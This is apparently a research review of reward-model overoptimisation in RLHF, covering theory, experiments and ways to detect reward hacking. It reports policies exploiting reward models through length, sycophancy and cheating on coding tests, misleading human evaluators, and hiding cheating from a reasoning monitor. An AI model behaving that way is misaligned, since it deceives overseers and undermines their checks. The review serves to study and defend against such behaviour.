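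Always choosing one particular response out of N equally likely ones takes exactly log N nats. So at about log(2pM) nats, the policy can already choose the best response that the data cover, and a larger budget doesn't help. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the useful budget. Doubling the ceiling on quality would take far more data, such as raising 2pM from a thousand to a trillion.

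The group also showed that a policy can come close to this ceiling. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives their complete ranking. Since log √M is half of log M, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when both budgets are large. The same holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, though averaging out the noise may take more data.

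To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from a 4-billion-parameter model and paired them, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the proxy's highest average gold score across all values of n.

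For the smallest proxy, a straight-line fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so the gains clearly slow down as data accumulate. A straight-line fit in log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than √log M. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over such a short range it is almost a linear function of log M. For the larger proxies with clean labels, however, √log M fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

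The group added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. The group used best-of-n and also reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it never trained a policy.

The theory doesn't explain why quality declines after the peak. Its ceiling is flat once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), so quality could either level off or collapse without contradicting it. The proof that the ceiling can nearly be reached uses a proxy that can't be overoptimised. This proxy scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy score equals its expected true quality, and a larger budget never lowers that quality. Real reward models don't have this property.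 In the experiment, the group measured gold scores over the whole range of n but fitted their formula only to the peaks, so it doesn't describe what happens beyond them.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget of about log(pM) nats and warn that a larger one risks overoptimisation. Their theorem supports the claim that extra budget is wasted, but not that it does harm. Developers also can't calculate this budget directly, because p is a property of the idealised model that nobody has measured.

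### Can a gold model stand in for people?

In these experiments the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size difference imitates the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The gold model also always gives the same response the same score, and it can easily score responses from every stage of training.

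Using a gold reward model in place of human judgement could make overoptimisation look milder than it is. Gold and proxy models are both neural networks, often trained on similar text, so they may make the same mistakes. If both overrate long answers, the gold score will rise as answers get longer, even if people would find them too long. Gao and colleagues list such shared errors as a reason their results might not transfer.

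Labellers' choices can also differ from what people really want. In Christiano and colleagues' early work with robots, a hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball, because that satisfied the people watching. A gold-model experiment can't reveal this kind of failure, since the gold score is correct by definition.

One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows how a gold model can differ from people. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 30,000 samples, it picked a sentence about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles. Most people would call this a worse answer, but the gold model scored it at 0.55. Averages over many prompts are more reliable than a single riddle, but averaging wouldn't remove a shared preference for such answers.

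The error can also go the other way, because an optimised policy's responses are unfamiliar to the gold model too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs. They then trained policies to write stories, using smaller judges that had learned from the gold model's labels. In one run, where the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 on an Elo scale and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of that size means the gold model would prefer a story from the policy at its peak about 85% of the time.

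As Raychev and colleagues point out, the 79% comes from stories written by humans, so it doesn't establish that people would agree, although they might. When the researchers repeated part of their comparison with a different learned judge, the results were inconclusive overall.

A second AI judge can catch some failures. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) treats a policy as "hacked" if its gold score improves while GPT-4's assessment worsens. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an experiment with no gold model, in which GPT-4o compared responses from different stages of training. But a language model may share the reward model's biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

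The rise and fall in true quality is well supported, because Stiennon and colleagues found it with human judges. It also seems safe to expect larger reward models and more data to delay the fall. But the fitted coefficients describe how one network imitates another, so they aren't a sound basis for choosing a KL budget for a reward model trained on human labels.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

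Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation also occurs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though it uses no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset.

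Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and barely or not at all with the largest model.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but do not show which formula is right.

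Correcting for length didn't remove the decline. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs and the win rate, so accuracy didn't help to identify the better policies.

They argue that this happens because many different policies can fit the same preference pairs equally well. Suppose only three responses are possible, A, B and C, and the reference model writes them equally often. One labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, and is lowest when they are equal. A policy that writes A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that writes C 99% of the time and A and B 0.5% of the time each, although no labeller has judged C. They also trained a small network on a single preference pair in a toy task.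 Under all three methods, the network gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the two sequences in the pair became less likely.

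## Which signals inside the reward model show that it has become unreliable?

A reward model's scores and hidden vectors can show that a response is unlike the model's training data. These signals need no new human labels, so developers can compute them for every response during optimisation. But a reward model may score an unfamiliar response correctly or overrate one that resembles its training data. The best-supported signals also require extra training, either of the reward model or of a separate detector.

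### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues proposed a very cheap signal that uses only the two scores in a pair. For scores r₀ and r₁, the energy score is:

E = −log(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁))

The energy score comes from classifiers, which return one number for each class. An unfamiliar input tends to get low numbers for every class, which makes its energy high. By analogy, high energy marks a pair of responses as unfamiliar to the reward model. Many other detectors need the hidden vectors, the training data or a change to the training method, all of which may be unavailable to someone who uses another company's reward model.

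The group tested the energy score on the translated summaries described earlier and measured its success with *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen shifted pair gets a higher energy than a randomly chosen familiar pair. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. For example, if two familiar pairs have energies of −3 and −2 and two shifted pairs have −2.5 and −1, the shifted pair has the higher energy in three of the four comparisons, so AUROC is 75%.

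| Translated part | AUROC | Shifted pairs missed when 5% of familiar pairs cause false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The last column follows the usual convention for FPR@95. By that measure, the energy score misses most shifted pairs unless the developer accepts many false alarms. The reward model still ranked 65.7% of the pairs with translated summaries correctly, so even a perfect detector of translated summaries would mostly flag pairs that the model ranks correctly.

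The energy score has a worse problem during optimisation, because it falls as reward scores rise. If both responses score 0, the energy is −log 2, or −0.69, and if both score 4, it is −4.69. Lower energy counts as more familiar, so a policy that raises its scores will produce responses that look more familiar, even if it does so by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Rewriting the formula shows why:

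E = −(r₀ + r₁)/2 − log(2 cosh((r₀ − r₁)/2))

The first term is the average score, and the second depends only on the gap between the scores. The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the average. Adding 4 to the score of every response to a prompt lowers the energy by 4 without changing any predicted choice. A classifier's loss does not determine the overall level of its outputs either, so the method relies on how trained networks tend to behave rather than on a guarantee from the loss.

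*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used a centring penalty like the one described earlier, which fixes the level of the scores by keeping their average near zero. Two scores of 4 would then stand out, and a developer could flag unusually high averages as well as low ones. But reinforcement learning is supposed to raise the scores, so this rule would flag successful training as well as exploitation. LeVine and colleagues tested translation and random word changes, neither of which aims for a high score.

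The Bradley–Terry confidence doesn't depend on the level of the scores, but it detected random word changes less well than the energy score did, and it was too high on translated summaries. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for tasks with an answer key, using a judge's calibrated probability that an answer is correct as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Over the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during a training run, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge on the same backbone. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. A judge's confidence can therefore stay informative while the policy changes, at least when answers are clearly right or wrong.

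### Disagreement between reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and compare their scores. The scores should be similar when the training data are sufficient to determine how good a response is, but may differ when the data are insufficient.

This is meant to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) contrasts it with *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the human labels. If half of all readers prefer one poem and half prefer another, more data won't remove the disagreement. A single reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response can capture this ambiguity, but the variance it predicts may be small even for responses unlike its training data.

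Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among reward models predicts their error. They gave copies of one pretrained model different random reward heads and different random samples of the training data, then fine-tuned each copy in full. The models had 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters and learned from the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. To measure error exactly, the researchers took the labels from another reward model instead of from people, and trained that model on all the data. They compared the error on each pair of summaries with the variance of the models' predicted probabilities.

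Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among reward models was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The models' average predictions were still well calibrated, meaning they were right about as often as their confidence implied. In a separate test with human labels, labelling the pairs on which the models disagreed most improved accuracy no more than labelling random pairs. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

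Similar reward models can make the same error, and disagreement between them won't reveal it. Suppose the error of reward model k on some response is s + uₖ, where s is the same for every model and uₖ is independent. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels s, so disagreement depends only on the uₖ. If s is 3 and every uₖ is close to zero, the models agree almost perfectly and all score the response about three points too high. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about using an ensemble as the training reward, where averaging removes independent errors but leaves shared ones.

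Reward heads can share errors that come from the backbone. If a frozen backbone turns a true answer and a false one into the same vector, each head gives both answers the same score. The scores may also match across heads, even though no head can distinguish the two answers.

The training data can also cause shared errors. In the earlier length example, every reward model limited to a straight line would learn nearly the same slope from the short training responses, so all of them would overrate long responses by about the same amount.

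Reward heads disagree about features that the training data don't cover. Each update moves a head's weights along the difference between two training vectors, so weights in unused directions keep their random initial values. Two heads that start with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 in such a direction will still score a new response one point apart for each unit it extends in that direction. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, includes a loss that helps preserve these differences by penalising movement away from the initial weights. Disagreement is therefore better at detecting new features than familiar ones that every model overrates.

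### More varied starting points

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether disagreement between reward models is more informative when the models are pretrained separately. They pretrained T5, an older language model, five times with different random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

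On familiar preference pairs, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 reward models was at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time. The response one model picked usually scored high with models from the same pretraining run and noticeably lower with the others. This is fairly direct evidence that sharing a pretraining run leads reward models to share errors.

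The reward models also disagreed more as optimisation continued. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how the reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty. It was lower between models from different pretraining runs, so disagreement between those models would be a stronger warning.

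Even so, all the reward models sometimes made the same mistake. In one case, they all gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't address the user's request. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and policies trained for factual accuracy wrote ones that were too short. Different random seeds could remove only some of the shared errors, because the five pretraining runs used the same architecture and text, and all the reward models for a task learned from the same labels.

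Reward models can also appear to disagree when they don't, because their raw scores may differ by an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by centring the scores and comparing rankings within each prompt, while Gleave and Irving compared predicted probabilities.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Pretraining several language models is too expensive for most developers. Cheaper methods train several small heads on one backbone, train several LoRA adapters, or estimate how much a single head's weights could vary while still fitting the data. *RewardUQ* puts these methods into a common form. Each response gets a score r and an uncertainty u, and its plausible scores run from r − βu to r + βu, where the multiplier β sets the width of the interval.

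Suppose response A scores 2.0, response B scores 0.8, and the interval around each score extends 0.8 points either way. A's true score could be as low as 1.2 and B's as high as 1.6. The intervals overlap, so the reward model can't confidently rank the pair. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that people prefer A could be anywhere from σ(1.2 − 1.6), or 40%, to σ(2.8 − 0), or 94%.

The comparison found that model size and starting point mattered most. Most earlier work started from general pretrained models and might have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling. This finding concerns accuracy and calibration on preference pairs. Starting from a tuned model doesn't solve the problem of shared errors, because the small heads or adapters still share a backbone.

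*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a way to get an interval for the reward from a single reward model. The model predicts several quantiles, such as the values that the reward should fall below 10% and 90% of the time, and conformal prediction turns them into intervals with a guaranteed coverage rate. The standard guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as those used to set the intervals. Optimising the policy breaks this assumption, so the intervals may be too narrow when developers need them.

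### Distance from the reference model's responses

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) looked for exploitation by flagging responses whose hidden vectors in the reward model lie far from those of the reference model's responses. For this to work, they first had to change how the reward model represents a response.

Their reward model, InfoRM, has an *information bottleneck* between the backbone and the score. For each response, the backbone's output determines a mean mᵢ and a spread sᵢ for each entry of a short vector, with 128 or 256 entries. During training, random noise with that spread is added to the mean, and a small network computes the reward from the result. The loss includes the usual Bradley–Terry term plus λ times this penalty for each response:

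½ Σᵢ (mᵢ² + sᵢ² − 1 − log sᵢ²)

This is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. An entry with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every response has zero divergence and carries no information. An entry with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 has a divergence of 2.3 nats. With λ = 0.1, the value that worked best, its penalty is 0.23, so the entry reduces the total loss only if it lowers the preference loss by more than 0.23.

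Training therefore tends to drop features that don't help predict preferences, but it can keep a misleading feature, such as length, if that feature predicts the training labels. In practice, policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter responses than those trained with an ordinary reward model. InfoRM was also slightly more accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks. On RewardBench, for example, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with Llama 2 7B and from 77.3% to 78.5% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

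To measure how unusual a response is, Miao and colleagues computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the bottleneck vectors for the reference model's responses. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new vector v is:

D = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between entries. Suppose a vector has two uncorrelated entries, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Moving the first entry by 1 from its mean gives a distance of 1, which is ordinary. Moving the second by the same amount gives a distance of 10, which is extremely unusual. Straight-line distance is the same for both changes, and in the group's tests it separated exploitative responses from normal ones much less clearly.

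If the reference vectors have k entries and are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Each response's D² can then be converted to a p-value, the probability that a reference response would be at least as far from the mean. The group flagged responses with a p-value below 0.01. With two entries, the threshold is D² = 9.2, or a distance of about 3. With 128 entries, D² averages 128 even for reference responses, and the threshold is about 168.

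The *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that the test flags. It should be about 1% for the reference model. If it rises to 30%, the policy's responses have moved well away from the reference model's usual ones in the reward model's representations.

### Tests on four models and fifteen datasets

Miao and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on fifteen prompt datasets. They asked GPT-4 to label a response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed far from the question. In every combination they plotted, the hacked responses were clear outliers, while the optimised policy's other responses stayed close to the reference model's.

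MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as such outliers appeared. The group used this rise to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 policy with an ordinary reward model. In GPT-4's evaluation, stopping early produced a better policy than either full training or training with a KL penalty. Because InfoRM only monitored training, a developer could use it without replacing the reward model that trains the policy.

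The distance can also serve as a regulariser. The group subtracted γD from each response's reward instead of using a KL penalty, and γ = 0.1 worked best. GPT-4 then compared the resulting Llama 2 policies, all trained with InfoRM as the reward model.

| Policy trained with the distance penalty, compared with | Prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Helpfulness | 28.2% | 47.6% | 24.2% |
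| No penalty | Harmlessness | 39.2% | 44.5% | 16.3% |
| KL penalty | Helpfulness | 57.0% | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| KL penalty | Harmlessness | 30.0% | 45.8% | 24.2% |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where the policy trained without a penalty still showed some exploitation. It also beat the KL penalty by a wide margin on helpfulness, which suggests that the KL penalty had prevented useful changes. The distance penalty lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the bottleneck vector stays in a familiar region.

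Miao and colleagues justify the penalty as a form of caution. Suppose the reward is a linear function of the vector. If training responses hardly vary in some direction, the data barely constrain the correct weight in that direction, so the reward could be badly wrong for a response that moves along it. Subtracting a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance gives roughly the lowest reward consistent with the data. The proof assumes that the reward model's training responses came from the reference model. In the experiments, those responses came from Anthropic's public preference data, while the reference models were trained on separate chatbot conversations. The distance therefore measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which may differ from its distance to the reward model's training data.

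GPT-4's labels are the main limit on the evidence. They cover only three obvious faults, so the results don't show whether the test would catch flattery or a well-written false answer. Human judges did not confirm the labels in these tests.

The test could also flag more than 1% of ordinary reference responses, despite its 1% threshold. The full set of vectors isn't normally distributed, so the group kept only the reference responses inside a high-probability region. Removing the outliers makes reference responses look less varied than they are.

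The test doesn't transfer to existing reward models. Miao and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model's hidden vectors were more scattered, and that outliers among them didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses. A developer must therefore train a reward model with the bottleneck before using the test.

### Would the test flag a good new response?

The Mahalanobis distance could flag a good response, because its formula contains no information about quality. Suppose the reward is linear in the vector. A response whose reward is three standard deviations above the reference average must then have a distance of at least 3, whether or not it deserves that reward. If the vector has two entries, that alone puts the distance close to the threshold. With 128 entries, it raises a typical D² only from 128 to about 136, well below the threshold of 168.

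However, a new style of answer may change many features at once. If the vectors moved by just over half a standard deviation in each of 128 independent directions, the test would flag about half of the responses. It might flag responses from a policy that had learned to check its work and cite evidence, just as it might flag those from a policy that had learned to repeat itself.

In the group's experiments, responses that GPT-4 considered normal mostly stayed near the reference responses, which is reassuring. But a response counted as normal if it was free of the three faults, even if it was no better than before. A stronger test would use responses that people rate as both unusual and excellent. Until someone runs that test, a rise in MOP is a good reason to inspect the policy's responses, but it doesn't prove that they have become worse.

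### Training a detector on deliberate exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a detector to recognise exploitation directly. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A classifier called the Auditor uses the reward model's last hidden vector to estimate the probability that the response is genuinely good. The Hacker also gets a higher reward when the Auditor misclassifies its responses as genuinely good, so the exploits become harder to detect as training continues.

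Some of the Hacker's responses score highly because they are good, so the group needed a way to choose examples of exploitation. For each prompt, they compared the Hacker's response with a preferred response and a rejected one from the original data, using this suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the Hacker's score minus the preferred response's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. If the Hacker's score is no higher than the preferred response's, G is zero. C is the cosine similarity between two changes in the hidden vector: from the rejected response to the Hacker's, and from the rejected response to the preferred one.

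Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If the Hacker's vector moved in nearly the same direction as the preferred response's (C = 0.9), S is only 0.2. If it moved in an almost unrelated direction (C = 0.1), S is 1.8 and the response is a likely exploit.

The method uses the original preference pairs but needs no labels for the Hacker's responses. The group also checked the genuine examples against measures of success for each task.

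In experiments across three reward models, the Auditor's AUROC was 0.82 for agreement with users' mistakes, 0.79 for excessive length and 0.84 for cheating on coding tests. On 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with high scores, the reward model's averages were nearly equal, at 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. The hidden vectors therefore contained information about exploitation that the reward head didn't use.

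Beigi and colleagues also report false-positive and false-negative rates of about 4% to 9%. These rates would imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, which is higher than the AUROCs they report, so the rates were probably measured on an easier set of responses. The reported AUROCs are a safer guide to new cases.

The Auditor worked less well on kinds of exploitation absent from its training. When the Auditor was trained on excessive agreement and tested on length, or the reverse, AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77. When it was trained on either of these and tested on cheating on code, or the reverse, AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62, not much better than guessing. The group also warns that the method may miss exploits that resemble real preferences or result from flaws in the preference data. For example, if labellers preferred confident wrong answers, the Auditor would learn to treat such answers as genuine.

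When the group trained a policy, they multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's probability. With Llama 3.1 8B, the policy gave in to users' mistaken objections 36.4% of the time, compared with 67.6% after ordinary PPO and 34.1% before reinforcement learning. When they instead retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses, the rate was 43.1%. Multiplication works only for positive rewards. Multiplying a reward of −3 by 0.1 raises it to −0.3, which would favour the suspicious response, so developers must first make sure the scores are positive.

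### When the policy learns to avoid the alarm

A signal may become less reliable once developers add it to the reward, because the policy is then optimised against the signal too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When researchers trained the model to satisfy the monitor, it continued to cheat but learned to keep the signs out of its reasoning. The same could happen with a distance penalty or an Auditor, so it makes sense to keep at least one signal out of training.

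The survey also describes *Evaluator Stress Tests*, which change the policy's responses in controlled ways and score them again. If removing the formatting lowers the reward more than damaging the content does, the reward model is probably relying on the formatting. These tests need only the reward model's scores, but a developer must know which features to change.

The table compares the signals as warnings, without counting the cost of using them to train a policy.

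| Signal | Cost | Access needed | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | Almost none | Scores for both responses | Higher scores make any response look more familiar |
| Disagreement, shared backbone | Several heads, adapters or fine-tuned models | Preference data and a pretrained model | Errors caused by the shared backbone or data |
| Disagreement, separate pretraining | Several pretraining runs | Pretraining and preference data | Errors caused by shared data or architecture |
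| Mahalanobis distance | One reward model with a bottleneck, then a small calculation per response | Preference data, hidden vectors and reference responses | Exploits that resemble reference responses; it may also flag good new responses |
| Auditor | About 72 hours on eight GPUs in the original experiments | A frozen reward model, its hidden vectors and preference data | New kinds of exploit and flaws in the preference data |
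| Stress tests | Extra scoring of altered responses | Scores | Features that the developer doesn't think to alter |

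## Which independent checks show that the score no longer tracks quality?

The most direct check is whether the reward model still predicts people's choices when they compare the current policy's responses. Checking against answer keys, separately trained reward models or language models that read transcripts requires fewer human labels, or none. These checks all add information that the reward model lacks, whereas an unusual hidden vector in the reward model shows only that the response is unusual. But a check can't reveal an error it shares with the reward model.

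### Fresh human labels

To measure on-policy accuracy, developers have the current policy write two responses to each of a sample of prompts and ask people which is better, without showing them the scores. They then compare the reward model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on pairs from the reference model. The number of pairs needed for each measurement is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

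Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when accuracy hasn't changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of detecting a real change. Distinguishing 72% accuracy from 65% takes about 690 labelled pairs at each measurement.

| Accuracy falls from 72% to | Labelled pairs per measurement |
|---|---|
| 62% | 340 |
| 65% | 690 |
| 68% | 2,060 |
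| 70% | 8,080 |

If a large test set has already shown that the reward model starts at 72% accuracy, about 340 new preference pairs are enough to detect a fall to 65%. That is few compared with the tens of thousands of pairs that developers often collect for training. Detecting a smaller drop takes many more pairs.

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the reward model has got worse, because the new pairs may be harder to judge. When accuracy fell on Stiennon and colleagues' optimised summaries, for example, the labellers also agreed with each other less. Developers can check for this by having a second person label some of the pairs.

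In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested a reward model trained on all their data. It was right on 74% of pairs from their early models, 70% from models using best-of-n, and 67% from models trained with reinforcement learning. They attributed the decline to better responses being harder to tell apart.

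Comparing different versions of the policy avoids this ambiguity. People choose between a response from the current policy and one from an earlier snapshot, and developers compare the current policy's win rate with the reward model's prediction. For example, a one-point rise in score predicts a win rate of 73%. If people prefer the newer policy only 55% of the time, it has improved much less than the score predicted. If they prefer it less than half the time, it has got worse. Detecting a true 55% preference takes about 780 comparisons.

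Bai and colleagues called comparison with human judgments the rigorous way to study robustness, and found that their reward model predicted much larger gains than crowdworkers reported. Much of the gap arose because the predictions were based on single responses added to existing conversations, while crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' own conversations, the predictions came much closer to the workers' choices. Developers should therefore have people and the reward model judge the same text.

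Fresh labels also fail as a check if the policy has learned to fool the labellers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF raised human approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two question-answering experiments and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators' error rate on the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A reward model that shared their mistakes would have looked accurate when tested against their labels. Giving labellers more time or better tools may help, but collecting more labels of the same kind won't.

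### A reward model trained on separate data

Fresh labels are slow and expensive to collect, so Bai and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't need them. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised policies against one, the *train* model, and used the other, the *test* model, to score the same responses. To make the scores comparable, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of several thousand responses.

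Suppose the train and test models' scores have both risen by 2 points partway through training. By the end, the train model's score is up 3.5 points and the test model's only 2.5. The one-point gap suggests that the policy has exploited errors specific to the train model, perhaps from noisy labels in its half of the data.

The train and test reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the test model gave lower scores than the train model. In experiments with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were more robust. The largest reward model eventually gave poor scores to policies trained against small ones.

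The test leaves fewer comparisons for training the reward model, but halving their number lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, according to the team's fitted formula for helpfulness data. Developers could also avoid this loss by running the test first and then training the final reward model on all the data.

Comparing two reward models trained on separate halves of the preference data can't reveal errors common to both halves. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Such choices would appear in both halves, so both reward models could learn to reward invented links. A policy that added more of these links would then raise both scores.

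Shared pretraining can also make a second reward model miss exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues warned that Anthropic's test may have understated exploitation because both reward models came from base models trained on the same text. In their own experiments, the shared errors they found persisted in larger models.

Adding more reward models doesn't remove the blind spot. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that the scores of a panel of judges can't identify an error common to all of them. Write judge j's score as quality plus error:

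rⱼ = q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h)

The scores are the same for any h, so only outside information or an extra assumption can separate quality from a shared error.

A panel of judges also adds less information when the judges share some of their errors. If J judges' errors have equal variances and an average correlation of ρ, the judges' mean score is as reliable as that of J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.6, five judges are as reliable as about 1.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be only as reliable as about 1.7.

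A stronger held-out judge makes errors too. If it underrates a response by one point, every reward model compared with it seems to overrate that response by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with unrelated errors can correct for this noise when estimating how much error the judges share. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checking program and a held-out judge.

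### Prompts with an answer key

For mathematics problems with known answers, developers can check every response during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) did this in the runs mentioned earlier. Each run had 100 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step, or 25,600 answers in total. An answer key marked each answer, but these marks did not affect training in the runs that used a learned judge.

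The experiment compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. The *decision judge* had a trained output head that returned the probability that an answer was correct. The *softmax judge* used the language model's probabilities for the letters labelling "correct" and "incorrect". The researchers calibrated both judges on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and then left them unchanged. The table shows how the judges performed on the policy's own answers.

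| Measure | Decision judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC for correct against incorrect answers | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is useful alongside calibration error because a judge that gives every answer the same probability, equal to the policy's overall accuracy, has a calibration error of zero but can't rank the answers.

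The last row is the most relevant to overoptimisation. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the average reward would have risen relative to true accuracy. With the decision judge, the difference between the two stayed nearly constant throughout training. The policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained on the answer key.

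The decision judge did worse in a run on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, while true accuracy was 0.17. The researchers attributed this overestimate to the calibration data, which contained problems of mixed difficulty. The share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout the run, so the policy doesn't seem to have been exploiting the judge. Developers therefore need to see how the error changes during training as well as how large it is.

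The evidence comes from one small policy, one random seed and one subject, and the company that built the decision judge ran the tests. The method also works only where answers can be checked. A developer could mix some checkable problems into a broader training run, but a reward model may stay accurate on algebra and still fail to detect a dull story or an insincere compliment.

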